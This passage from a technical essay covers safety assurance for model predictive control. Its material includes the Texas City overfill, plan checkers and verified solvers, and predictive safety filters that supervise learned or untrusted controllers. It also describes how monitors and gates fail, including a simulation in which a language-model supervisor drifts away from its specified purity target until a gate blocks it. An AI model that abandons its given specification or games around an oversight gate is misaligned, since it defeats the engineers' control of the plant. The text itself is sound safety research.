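| 1:04 pm | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The reading fell because the transmitter measured how strongly the liquid pushed up on a submerged body. Once the liquid covered the body completely, the push depended only on the liquid's density. In the CSB's tests, the flooded transmitter read 100 per cent at a density of 0.705 times that of water. At 300°F the liquid's density was about 0.55 times that of water, which corresponds to a reading of $0.55/0.705$, or 78 per cent. As the crew heated the tower, the liquid became less dense, so the reading fell even though the level was rising. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid.

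The operator at the control board believed that the tower was safe as long as the level reading stayed within the transmitter's range, and the reading did stay in range all morning. An MPC controller with a hard limit of 100 per cent on the measured level could also have kept to its limit at every step while the tower filled, because that limit does not constrain the true level when the instrument is wrong.

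The CSB's technical findings concern the closed valve, the instruments, staffing, procedures and equipment, and they don't mention a predictive controller. The accident is therefore not evidence that MPC is dangerous, and it doesn't show whether MPC has contributed to accidents elsewhere. The wrong reading also didn't cause the overflow by itself. A reading of 78 per cent was still above the level loop's target of 50, so the loop would probably have drained the tower if the operator had left it in automatic.

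The other layers did little to help. The transmitter's own alarm had been on since the night shift, and crews were used to filling the tower past the alarm level during startups. A second alarm had its own switch, but worn parts had jammed it. The tower had no automatic high-level trip. When liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, its weight opened three relief valves, which sent it to a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. In the simple calculation, a relief valve that opens counts as a success, even if, as here, there is no flare to burn the vapour.

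The drum's alarm failed too, probably because its float had a hole in it. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a metal rod, which would not have revealed the hole. The formula $\lambda T/2$ holds only if the test finds the fault. If it doesn't, the relevant interval is the whole time since the float was last intact, not six months.

On paper, BP relied on safeguards that hardly existed. Safety reviewers had concluded that the tower could not credibly overfill, citing its level transmitter and alarm. Yet nobody had classed these instruments as safety-critical, and the CSB found no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years. The tower had 19 startups in that period, and the CSB found that high levels were common during startups. If more than half of those startups had needed a high-level trip, the demand rate would have been at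 least two a year, or 20 times the once-in-ten-years rate used in the calculation above.

After a similar explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, the British safety regulator had recommended an automatic device to prevent overfilling, such as one that shuts off the feed. A high-level trip with its own sensor could have done this, but not if the sensor was a second transmitter of the same type and calibration, which would have given the same falling reading once the liquid covered it. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tower would have been a better check, because the weight of the liquid keeps increasing as the tower fills.

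A mathematical model could have helped as well. That morning the control system recorded 20,000 barrels a day going into the tower and, because of another faulty reading, about 4,100 coming out. That difference should have raised the level by about 31 feet an hour. Within ten minutes, the gap between the predicted and measured levels would have exceeded the transmitter's span. Nobody noticed the imbalance because the display put the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the balance. Because of their bias correction, most commercial controllers would have treated the gap as a disturbance and kept running. The model could have protected people only if a gap that large set off an alarm or stopped the feed.

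## From the theorem to the running controller

A safety proof for an MPC controller is about equations, but a plant runs on a computer program connected to instruments and valves. Four separate claims have to be true before the proof applies to the plant:

1. The theorem is valid, so its conclusion really does follow from its assumptions.
2. The assumptions hold for the plant, including the model and the bound on disturbances.
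3. At every step, the optimiser returns a plan that meets the constraints before the controller has to act.
4. The code carries out the algorithm that the theorem describes.

Most of the research papers discussed so far prove a theorem and then simulate the controller. If the simulation uses the model and disturbances that the theorem assumes, it can't test those assumptions. It also tests the solver and the code only in the states it reaches. Yet a mistake anywhere can cause an accident. For example, if a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus, the controller could heat the made-up reactor when it needs cooling, however good the theorem is.

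Engineers have to use plant tests and their own judgement to decide whether the assumptions hold, but mathematics and careful programming can do much to support the other three claims.

### Checking a plan is easier than finding one

Checking a plan is simpler than finding a good one, which requires an optimiser, a complicated program. The check only involves simulating the model and testing a list of inequalities, including the requirement to end in the terminal set.

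A plan that passes is a certificate that the modelled plant can stay within its limits indefinitely. This is true wherever the plan came from, even a buggy optimiser or somebody's guess.

In realistic problems, checking a solution takes much less computation than finding one. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026) describes a controller that guides one spacecraft towards another in orbit around Mars. Its optimisation problem has 90 variables and 276 linear inequalities, and the solver may take up to 20,000 iterations. A checker would only have to simulate 30 steps and test the 276 inequalities. In a robust controller like this, the inequalities include margins for disturbances, so the check is reliable only if those margins were calculated correctly.

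When the optimiser reports that no plan exists, a checker can sometimes confirm that too. For example, when the made-up reactor's temperature is 3.52, its next temperature is $5.28+u$. Keeping that at or below the limit of 4 requires $u\le-1.28$, but the cooling limit requires $u\ge-1$. These inequalities contradict each other, so the checker doesn't need to search through possible plans. Farkas's lemma guarantees that any linear inequalities with no common solution can be combined into a contradiction like this. In general, nonlinear problems have no equally simple test.

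### The old plan as a fallback

A plan that passed the check at one step also protects the plant if the optimiser fails at the next. The controller stores the plan and, at each new step, shifts it forward and adds a move from the terminal law. It adopts a different plan only if the optimiser delivers one in time and the checker accepts it.

The earlier plan starts with the made-up reactor at 1.7 and applies full cooling for three steps. If the optimiser crashes just after finding this plan and never runs again, the controller finishes the plan and then keeps applying the terminal law, which brings the temperature ever closer to the target. A tube controller can do the same under disturbances by following its old nominal plan and correcting any deviation from it at every step.

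The fallback has to contain everything the checker needs. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) specifies such a fallback for a controller that learns its model while running. The controller shifts the previous inputs and predicted tube sizes forward by one step, then repeats the last tube size at the end. This plan stays feasible as long as the set of possible models never grows.

Any feasible plan is enough to keep the plant within its limits. Stability requires a little more, though the plan still doesn't have to be the best one. Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings gave the conditions in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)* in 1999. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (Sambharya, Anand and Pappas, 2026) summarises them as a feasible plan at the start, a cost that decreases at every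 step, and a suitable terminal set and terminal cost.

With the costs used earlier for the reactor, $x^2+u^2$ per step and $8x_N^2/3$ at the end, the plan from 1.7 costs 12.65. One step later, the shifted plan costs 8.76. The controller can therefore accept any feasible plan that costs 8.76 or less, and use the shifted plan if the optimiser doesn't find one. The best possible plan here costs 8.75, so even a perfect optimiser would lower the cost by only about a tenth of one per cent.

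### Solvers that run late or round badly

If the optimiser hasn't finished when the controller has to act, and there is no fallback, the plant runs without feedback. Nearly every solver therefore lets users cap the number of iterations. In *EIQP*, Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025) call using this cap to guarantee the execution time "cheating", because it doesn't guarantee the quality of the answer. Some solvers may not satisfy the constraints until they converge, so stopping one early may produce a plan that violates them.

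A proper guarantee needs a bound on how many iterations the solver takes to reach a stated accuracy, which is hard to establish for some popular methods. Active-set methods, which search for the combination of limits that the optimal solution reaches exactly, are often fast in practice, but in the worst case their iterations can grow exponentially with problem size. Researchers can calculate the worst case for a particular controller in advance, but this takes a lot of computation, and the result no longer applies if the model changes while the controller runs.

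Wu and colleagues instead propose a method for quadratic programs whose number of iterations is always exactly

$$\left\lceil\frac{\log\big((n+1)/\epsilon\big)}{-\log\big(1-0.414213/\sqrt{n+1}\big)}\right\rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of constraints and $\epsilon$ the required accuracy. The plant's state and the numbers in the model make no difference. If no plan exists, the method also detects that, so the controller can switch to a backup in time.

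For an accuracy of one in a million, the formula gives 438 iterations with 100 constraints and 5,548 with 10,000. The heuristic method behind most interior-point software will probably need fewer than 50, but it has no proof of convergence and fails on some problems. The certified method gives up average speed for a predictable worst case. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports a fivefold speedup over an earlier certified method, with the same kind of worst-case bound, for problems whose only constraints are upper and lower limits on each variable. To convert any of these iteration counts into seconds, an engineer also needs to know how long each iteration takes on the plant's computer.

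Many controllers have so much time to spare that certifying the solver's speed would add little. Iskender's solver took a median of 4 milliseconds and at most 549 milliseconds over 18,000 runs, and the spacecraft acts only every 200 seconds. Iskender notes that these times are measured, not certified, but the solver would have to take more than 300 times as long as its slowest run to miss the deadline. A refinery controller that runs once a minute may also have a comfortable margin. Certified solvers matter more for drones and cars, which have to act many times a second.

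Rounding is a different problem, because extra time doesn't remove it. A solver stops when its answer is accurate enough, and that answer may break a constraint slightly. In an unstable plant, the error can grow. The made-up reactor can be held at a temperature of exactly 2, but only with full cooling (−1). If the solver once returns −0.999999 instead, the temperature rises to 2.000001. Even with full cooling at every later step, it keeps rising and passes the limit of 4 after another 36 steps. A designer can prevent this by tightening the constraints in the optimisation problem by slightly more than the solver's tolerance.

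### Local optima

When the model is linear and the penalties are quadratic, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. Nonlinear models lose this property. For example, a spacecraft may have room to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and no series of small improvements will turn one route into the other without going through the obstacle. Solvers for such problems usually stop at a KKT point, where the plan meets the constraints and no small change gives a first-order improvement. Olucak and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee the running time for these problems in general, which is one reason their controller solves a small convex problem instead.

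Many stability proofs for nonlinear MPC assume that the solver finds the global optimum. Sambharya and colleagues argue that this is usually unrealistic in the time available, so they analyze the imperfect controller as it is. Their program searches a whole set of starting states, and every input the controller might return in each, for the combination that gives the worst behavior. If even that behavior is acceptable, the search amounts to a computer-assisted proof for the whole set.

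They apply this to controllers that return KKT points and to controllers that replace the nonlinear model with a linear approximation at each step. For both, the method can prove stability and calculate how much the imperfect solutions degrade performance. For the linearised controller, it can also prove that the optimisation problem is feasible at all times from every state in the set. This is stronger than recursive feasibility, which does not guarantee that the first problem has a solution.

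The search happens before the controller is installed, so it can take much longer than one control step, but it requires solving hard nonlinear problems over all the states at once. Checking each plan as it arrives is far easier, although it gives no advance assurance that the controller will find a plan. The check is especially important for a controller based on a linear approximation, because its plan may stay within the limits in the approximation but break them in the full model.

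### Machine-checked theorems

Reviewers may miss mistakes in a long proof. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, write that published work on control contains gaps, hidden assumptions and sometimes outright errors. They recommend Lean, a language in which people write proofs as code and a small program called the kernel checks every step. As with a plan and its checker, a careless person or an AI system can write the proof, because the kernel accepts only valid steps.

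One of their examples is a Lean proof that an interval is invariant. If $x(k+1)=ax(k)$ and $|a|\le1$, a state that starts between $-r$ and $r$ stays there forever. The proof shows this for one step, then extends it to all steps by induction. The made-up reactor's terminal set is the case $a=0.5$, $r=1$, but someone would still have to check that the terminal law respects the input limit.

Another example is a lemma in Ljung's well-known 1999 textbook on fitting models to data, about recovering random noise from the disturbance it produced. The textbook's proof changes the order of an infinite double sum, which isn't always valid. When Mejari and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, they had to justify that step, and found that the lemma holds with probability one but not for every possible noise sequence. If the noise is bounded, the lemma holds for every sequence. The correction is small,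 but it matters in a field whose guarantees are meant to cover every disturbance.

In *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, Doll and Shames (2026) are building a library of such proofs, starting with Lyapunov stability and a theorem about feedback between two systems. They warn that Lean checks theorems but not definitions. If someone enters the reactor's temperature limit as 40 instead of 4, Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong limit.

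Machine-checked control theory is still at an early stage. Earlier results include a proof about a controller that swings a pendulum upright. None of the individual results that Mejari and colleagues cite concerns a predictive controller, though they also list two general collections of Lean proofs that may include such a result.

### Verified code

Even when the theorem is valid, the code that implements the controller can contain mistakes. *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control* (Cohen, Feron and Garoche, 2020) addresses this by verifying the C code of an MPC solver. Each function has a contract, which states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. The program Frama-C turns the contracts into logical formulas, and an automatic prover, Alt-Ergo, tries to prove them.

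They chose the ellipsoid method because its proof is relatively simple. The solver begins with an ellipsoid that contains every feasible plan. It tests the plan at the centre, rules out one half of the ellipsoid, and encloses the other half in a new, smaller ellipsoid. After

$$N=2n(n+1)\log\!\left(\frac{R}{r}\,\frac{V}{\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds, it is certain to have found a feasible plan whose cost is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Here $n$ is the number of variables, $V$ is the largest possible difference in cost between feasible plans, and $R$ and $r$ are the radii of a ball that contains all the feasible plans and a ball that fits among them.

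The method is slow. If the fraction inside the logarithm is a million, ten variables need about 3,040 rounds, and the 90 variables of Iskender's spacecraft controller would need about 226,000. Cohen and colleagues accept this because the accuracy of faster methods is very hard to guarantee. They analyse rounding errors separately and modify the method to prevent the ellipsoids from becoming extremely long and thin, which would make the numbers in the program grow exponentially.

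Their result also relies on the basic rules of vectors and matrices, which the prover accepts without proof. The iteration bound assumes that the plant's state is within a fixed distance of the origin at every step, and that every state within that distance has feasible plans with some room around them. The bound does not show that the plant will stay that close. Recursive feasibility is the kind of theorem that could fill this gap, so the verified code and the control theory depend on each other.

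A designer who only wants assurance about the limits could verify just the plan checker and the fallback, which consist mainly of multiplications, additions and comparisons. They can run beside a fast, unverified solver. If the solver fails, the plant loses some performance but keeps a plan that passed the check.

### When the proof and the test concern different controllers

Iskender proves recursive feasibility for one version of the spacecraft controller and reports extensive simulations of a different version. The spacecraft starts 15 kilometres behind its target and must stop 1 kilometre away. It must stay within a corridor extending 500 metres to each side, and its speed in each direction may not exceed 3 metres per second.

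The proof requires every plan to end in an ellipsoidal terminal set. The solver in the simulations accepts only linear constraints, so it can't enforce an ellipsoid. The accompanying code has an option to use a box instead, but the box surrounds the ellipsoid and so allows plans that end outside the terminal set. The main campaign ran without any terminal constraint. Iskender acknowledges that the recursive feasibility guarantee did not produce the reported results and leaves a test of the full controller to future work.

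With medium disturbances, the simplified controller still reached the stopping point without breaking a limit in 95 per cent of 300 trials, while ordinary MPC with a fixed safety margin broke a limit in every trial. This is good evidence that the tightened limits help. But the simplified controller was left without a plan about 0.7 times per trial, even though the simulated noise and thrust errors stayed within their assumed bounds. Recursive feasibility would have ruled this out after a feasible start.

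When the controller had no new plan, it switched to a simple feedback law that ignores the limits on position and speed. Following its previous plan instead would have preserved the guarantee through a short failure, unless the first optimization problem had no solution. Another theorem in the paper shows that a feasible plan, with feedback corrections, keeps the spacecraft within its limits for all 30 steps, or 100 minutes, under any disturbance within the bound. With extreme disturbances, the controller used the simple law 9.5 times per trial, and the median trial's worst violation was 1,960 metres, compared with half a metre for ordinary MPC.

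The recursive feasibility proof would also benefit from a machine check. Its outline in the main text reuses the old inputs unchanged after a disturbance, but the margins are wide enough only if those inputs include a feedback correction for the disturbance. The size of the terminal set depends on how quickly errors shrink, measured by a number that the paper gives as 0.016 in several places and as 0.94 in another. With 0.016, the set extends about 152 metres to each side and fits inside the corridor, but 0.94 would make it about 29 times as wide, which is too wide to fit. The other figures in the paper agree with 0.016, so 0.94 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

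## Predictive control as a check on learned controllers

An MPC controller can also check the decisions of an unverified controller. This is probably control engineering's closest match to the architecture of Dalrymple and colleagues, in which a verifier must approve every output of an AI system. The unverified controller is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, scores the results and adjusts the network to score better.

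Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a controller will stay within limits, either during training or afterwards. The usual constrained versions only keep the expected total of violations below a threshold, so a controller that badly overheats one batch in 500 could satisfy such a constraint. Chemical plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, including while the controller is still learning.

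One response is to give the algorithm less to decide. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) let it tune only the settings of an operating recipe and the simple controllers that carry it out. In simulations of a polymerisation reactor, the result came close to optimal control. They say the method handles constraints better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which is a weaker claim than a guarantee.

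### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, leave the learned controller free to propose anything and put an MPC problem between it and the plant. When the controller proposes an input $u_L$, their predictive safety filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\|u_L-u_0\|$$

$$x_0=x(k),\qquad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad x_i\in X,\qquad u_i\in U,\qquad x_N\in S$$

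and applies $u_0$. Here $X$ and $U$ are the permitted states and inputs. $S$ is a safe set, from which a known simple controller can keep the plant within its limits for ever.

If the learned controller's proposed input is the first move of some plan that meets the constraints, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the nearest input that does begin such a plan. Its objective is only to minimize the change to the proposed input, with no term for profit or a target. The plan's remaining moves are a backup that the plant will probably never need.

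The set $S$ doesn't have to be invariant. Under the simple controller, the plant may leave $S$ for a while as long as it stays within the limits, so the filter may find no plan at the next step even if its model is perfect. It then tries again with a horizon one step shorter, which always works because the rest of the previous plan is a solution. If this happens at every step, the plant reaches $S$ when the horizon runs out, and the simple controller takes over.

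### One cycle on the reactor

The made-up reactor follows $x(k+1)=1.5x(k)+u(k)$, and a controller can hold it only if $|x|$ is at most 2. Let $S$ be that whole range, and let the temperature be 1.9. The table shows what the filter does with four proposals.

| Proposed input | Temperature it would lead to | Input the filter applies | Actual next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | −0.85 | 2 |
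| 0 | 2.85 | −0.85 | 2 |
| −0.9 | 1.95 | −0.9 | 1.95 |
| −1 | 1.85 | −1 | 1.85 |

When the learned controller proposes 0, the filter returns −0.85, the smallest change that keeps the next temperature at or below 2. Neither of the rejected proposals would have broken the temperature limit of 4 at the next step, so a check on that step alone would have passed both. If the controller proposes 0 again when the temperature is 2, the filter applies full cooling and the temperature stays at 2.

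The filter is stricter if the designer knows only the smaller safe set $|x|\le1$, because its plan must return the state to that set within the horizon. For the same proposal, it would apply −0.88 with a ten-step horizon and −0.98 with a six-step horizon. With five steps, it would have no plan from $x=1.9$.

### Why the learned controller can be anything

The proposal $u_L$ appears in the objective but not in the constraints, so it has no effect on which plans are acceptable. The filter always applies the first move of an acceptable plan, and the rest of that plan is a way to keep the plant within its limits afterwards. The proposal could therefore come from a half-trained network, a random number generator or an attacker trying to overheat the reactor. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that it could also come from a human driver. Engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof,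 as long as the network affects the plant only through the input that the filter checks.

The proof still holds only if the first problem is feasible and the model is accurate. For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits at each successive step of the plan and require the plan to stay where the model's estimated error is small. They prove that, for any amount of tightening, the plant stays within its limits at all future steps with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough. The theorem doesn't give the error threshold, so they suggest finding it by simulation.

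They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, which a controller had to learn to swing upright without going more than five degrees past the top. The initial data covered only the region near the hanging position. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds, the pendulum was upright and had broken no limits, while the same learning method without the filter broke them. Tightening the limits removed about 38 per cent of the permitted range by the end of each 20-step plan. They chose the amount of tightening by random simulation, so the test shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't confirm that the theorem's conditions hold.

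### Barrier functions and backup controllers

Control barrier functions do the same job without looking ahead. Olucak and colleagues define one as a function $h(x)$ that is negative inside a safe region and zero at its edge, such that in every state some permitted input satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u)\le\alpha\big(-h(x)\big)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The plant may approach the edge only more and more slowly, and may not cross it. A filter based on $h$ changes the proposal as little as needed to satisfy this inequality. For many systems, finding that change means solving a very small quadratic program.

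For the reactor, one can use $h=|x|-2$ and let each step cover at most half the remaining distance to the edge. If the temperature is 1.9, the next temperature can then be at most 1.95, so a proposal of 0 becomes −0.9.

The hard part is finding $h$. The obvious candidate, $|x|-4$, fails because at 3.52 no input keeps the reactor below 4. The designer has to find a region that the plant can stay in and that covers all the conditions in which it will run. The predictive filter needs only a small safe set in advance and computes the rest while the plant runs.

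A still simpler arrangement switches to a backup controller. The designer computes a safe set and a backup controller that keeps the plant in it. If the learned controller proposes an input that would take the plant out of the set, the backup controller's input replaces the proposed one. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) lists Simplex, shielding and runtime assurance as names for designs in which a simple, trusted mechanism surrounds a complicated controller.

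Suppose the reactor's backup is the law $u=-x$ with the set $|x|\le1$. When the state is 0.9, a proposed input of 0 would lead to 1.35, so the backup takes over and applies −0.9. A predictive filter with the same law and set and a three-step horizon would allow the proposed input, because later inputs can bring the state from 1.35 back into the set. Looking three steps ahead extends the usable range from 1 to 1.70. But simply switching to the backup is easier to check, and it moves the reactor to 0.45, well away from the edge of the set.

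| Method | Needed in advance | Calculated at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive filter | A model, its error bound, and a small safe set with a controller for it | A plan over the whole horizon |
| Barrier function | A model, its error bound, and a function describing the whole safe region | One small optimisation without prediction |
| Backup switching | A model, its error bound, and a safe set as large as the intended operating range, with a controller for it | One prediction and a yes-or-no check |

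According to Wabersich and Zeilinger, earlier methods for computing safe sets and backup controllers either scaled badly to complex systems or worked only with simple kinds of model.

### Neural copies of a predictive controller

Engineers can also train a neural network to reproduce the inputs that an MPC controller would choose, then run the network in its place with far less computation. The older way to avoid optimising at every step is to store the solutions in a table, but Olucak and colleagues note that the work needed to prepare it grows exponentially with the number of states. Bloor and colleagues describe a related study in which Anandan and colleagues inferred an operating policy for a crystallisation process from a nonlinear MPC controller.

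A network that closely copies an MPC controller can still break a limit, because it doesn't check constraints. One way to get a guarantee is to treat the copying error as a disturbance. If the network's control input is always within 0.1 of the MPC controller's, the error affects the reactor like a disturbance of up to 0.1. A robust MPC controller allows for disturbances of that size, so a network that copies it can hold the reactor if $|x|$ is at most 1.8.

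The designer then has to show that the error never exceeds 0.1. For a small network, a program may be able to search all the states for the worst error. For a large one, random tests are more practical but give a weaker result. If 4,603 randomly chosen states all pass, one can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than one state in 1,000 would fail. This applies only if the plant visits states about as often as the tests sampled them, which is probably not true of a plant that spends its time near its limits. A third option is to pass the network's output through a safety filter. Copying errors then reduce performance but not safety, although the filter brings back some of the computation the network was meant to avoid.

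Olucak and colleagues compute an approximate safe set and cost function offline, using polynomials rather than neural networks. The search for these polynomials enforces the standard terminal conditions, so the safety proof applies to the approximation itself, regardless of how closely it matches the original. Where that search is possible, it seems a better basis for a guarantee than sampling.

### Learned controllers in working plants

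A reinforcement-learning controller has already run part of a chemical plant, apparently without any of these filters. Yokogawa (2022) reports a test on a distillation column at a JSR (now ENEOS Materials) plant in Japan, where the controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It operated two valves to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had previously set these valves by hand, because neither PID control nor the plant's more advanced controllers could handle sudden changes in the weather.

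The companies introduced the controller gradually. It learned on a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then compared its decisions with past operating data and with live data, and veteran operators judged whether its instructions were sensible. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators typed in the controller's suggestions by hand at this stage. When it later controlled the valves directly, the plant kept its existing interlocks, which block dangerous operations, and had a plan for AI malfunctions. Plant staff said they could stop the AI and return to normal control. During the 35 days, several operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

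ENEOS Materials officially adopted the controller in March 2023, after it had run for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) says that no problems occurred and that steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control. These are the companies' own figures. Yokogawa (2023) also says that the same AI model remained usable after a maintenance shutdown in which the plant was modified. But in a later account, Yokogawa says that a new version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two statements may be about different changes, but they leave it unclear how well the controller tolerates changes to the plant.

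The published safeguards include no predictive filter, no barrier function and no proof that the limits hold. The test therefore supports introducing a learned controller carefully, with conventional protection as backup. It also provides little evidence about rare failures. Even if the controller failed three times a year on average, about one year in 20 would have no failures.

Later deployments look similar. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa again trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. Initial results included a 10 to 15 per cent reduction in the use of steam and of amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gas, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't mention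 a formal filter either.

Other companies have operators decide whether to act on a model's advice. Evonik and Imubit (2026) describe a pilot in Singapore in which a learned model advises operators but does not control the plant. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that AI-based models recommend operating conditions at sites in Marl and Antwerp. Operators review the recommendations before acting on them, although Evonik is working on sending results to the control system automatically.

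### Errors that the filter inherits

A filter inherits its model's errors. If the reactor's true growth factor is 1.6 instead of 1.5, no controller can stop the state from rising once it exceeds about 1.67, yet the filter accepts states up to 2. At 1.9, the filter's input of −0.85 takes the state to 2.19 instead of the predicted 2, and even full cooling can't reverse the rise.

Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second MPC problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. Like any soft constraint, this helps only while the plant can still recover. Tightening the limits and keeping plans where the model is well tested make unrecoverable states less likely, but both depend on a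 sound estimate of the model's error.

The learned controller may also share the filter's errors. If engineers use the same equations in the training simulator and the filter, any side reaction those equations omit will be missing from both. The controller may then learn to operate in the conditions that the filter wrongly accepts, much as a single faulty sensor can send a wrong reading to both a control loop and its trip.

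### Strong optimisers at the edge

If a hotter reactor makes more product, a well-trained controller will keep proposing more heat, and the filter will keep correcting each proposal to the input that leaves the temperature at exactly 2. A disturbance of only 0.01 then makes failure inevitable, and fourteen steps later the temperature passes 4.

The natural reply is that refineries run near their limits on purpose, and that a robust filter would leave a margin. With a disturbance bound of 0.1, the filter would stop the reactor at 1.8. If the bound is correct, operating at that limit is as safe as operating anywhere else the filter allows.

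But a stronger optimiser makes a wrong bound much more dangerous. From 1.8, a disturbance above 0.3 takes the reactor past 2 even with full cooling. Suppose such a disturbance occurs once in 10,000 steps and the controller runs once a minute. A reactor that spends 1 per cent of its time at the edge would pass 2 this way about once in two years, and one that is always at the edge would do so about once a week. Years of safe operation under a weaker controller are therefore poor evidence that the same filter will be safe with a stronger one. Engineers can lower the learned controller's score whenever the filter intervenes, so that training favours proposals that need no correction, but this training is not guaranteed to succeed.

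### When the filter intervenes too often

The filter's objective is to stay close to the proposal, so it can hold a plant in an expensive state indefinitely. If the learned controller always proposes 0, the reactor stays at 2 and needs full cooling at every step, although it would need none at its target temperature. Wabersich and Zeilinger accept that the filter won't necessarily control the plant well. They suggest training the learned controller with the filter in place, so that it learns how the plant and filter behave together.

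Rosenthal measured the effect of interventions in a simulation where a large language model sets two purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes and an MPC controller steers the column toward them. Before each change, a gate copies the state of the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the new targets, and checks whether it breaks any of nine limits. If it does, the gate keeps the last accepted targets. The gate doesn't require the copy to be in a safe set at the end of the 30 minutes. Its model is also identical to the simulated column, so the experiment can't show how the gate would perform with an inaccurate model.

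In one set of conditions, after the feed rate rose by 20 per cent, the language model abandoned the specified purity in six of ten runs and repeatedly reset its target to the column's current purity. The gate cut the median control error from 6.40 to 0.49, but it didn't bring the column back to its specification. It accepted the early steps of the drift because each new target was harmless for 30 minutes, and by the time it intervened, the last accepted target had drifted too. In one run, the gate blocked the language model's attempt to return to the specification because this would have required a negative flow. A one-line change to the language model's instructions eliminated the drift.

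Over the whole study, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. It blocked 534 of those because the purity specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so tiny overshoots counted as violations. In another set of conditions, the gate blocked the first proposal in all 50 runs, and the runs ended there because the gate had no earlier target to fall back on. A small gap between the specification and the limit would probably have prevented most of these blocks.

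Frequent intervention could also improve control. Under normal conditions, after a 20 per cent drop in feed, the gate blocked 110 of 120 proposals and the control error was 0.061, compared with 0.198 without the gate. The gate kept replacing the language model's targets with the original specification, which was the better choice.

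## How far the guarantees match guaranteed safe AI

In theory, robust MPC comes close to meeting the definition of guaranteed safe AI, if one accepts the model and disturbance bound that its proofs assume. The MPC that companies sell and run is much further from meeting it. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each approach would provide if someone managed to build it. These scales help to show where each kind of MPC falls short, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't grade any process controller, so the placements below are judgements, and some are debatable.

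### The plant model as a world model

Level 0 has no explicit world model, and level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. Level 3 uses a probabilistic model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the world model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

A linear model fitted to step-test data seems to belong above level 1, even though software chose its coefficients to match the records and nobody derived them from chemistry. It is much easier to inspect than a neural network, for which level 1 is probably right. With a furnace model, for example, an engineer can read off how much an extra unit of fuel raises the temperature, and after what delay, and can reject the model if it gets the direction wrong. A step test is also an experiment, so the model describes causes and not just correlations.

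A carefully reviewed model of a small unit therefore seems close to level 3 within the range of the tests. It falls a little short because most commercial controllers make a single prediction without estimating its uncertainty. Large models seem less likely to come close. The 1999 olefins controller had 170,649 possible relationships between its inputs and outputs, and although most were probably zero, it is unlikely that anyone audited them all.

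Engineers can also write a model by hand from mass and energy balances. Dalrymple and colleagues think hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, would reach level 4 or 5. For a chemical reactor, that rating seems too high. The model usually contains coefficients estimated from test data and leaves out any side reaction its author didn't think of, so without a formal proof that it follows from physics, level 3 fits better.

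Robust MPC papers are hard to place on the scale because it grades how the model was made and checked, while a theorem takes the model as given. The proof for a tube controller is equally valid for a well-tested plant model and an invented one, so its level depends on the plant it is applied to.

The papers handle uncertainty as the proposal requires. Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition lets a world model return a set of probability distributions for the next state. A disturbance bound is a simple case of this. If the made-up reactor is at temperature $x$ and receives input $u$, its next temperature lies within 0.1 of $1.5x+u$, and the model allows every distribution over that range.

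### Temperature limits as a specification

Level 3 on the specification scale covers hand-written specifications of limited safety properties that are fairly easy to express formally. The reactor's limit, $|x|\le4$, is a clear example, so both robust and commercial MPC belong at level 3. Level 6 would require specifying a comprehensive property, such as that the plant harms nobody, and level 7 would require specifying everything humans might want in every context.

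Soft limits make it harder to say how closely commercial controllers match guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be completely satisfied, so that further optimisation gains nothing. A penalty on slack variables alone meets this condition, because it falls to zero once every output is within its limits. But the controller minimises the sum of that penalty and others, such as one for missing a target, so it may violate a limit the engineer specified if doing so lowers the total.

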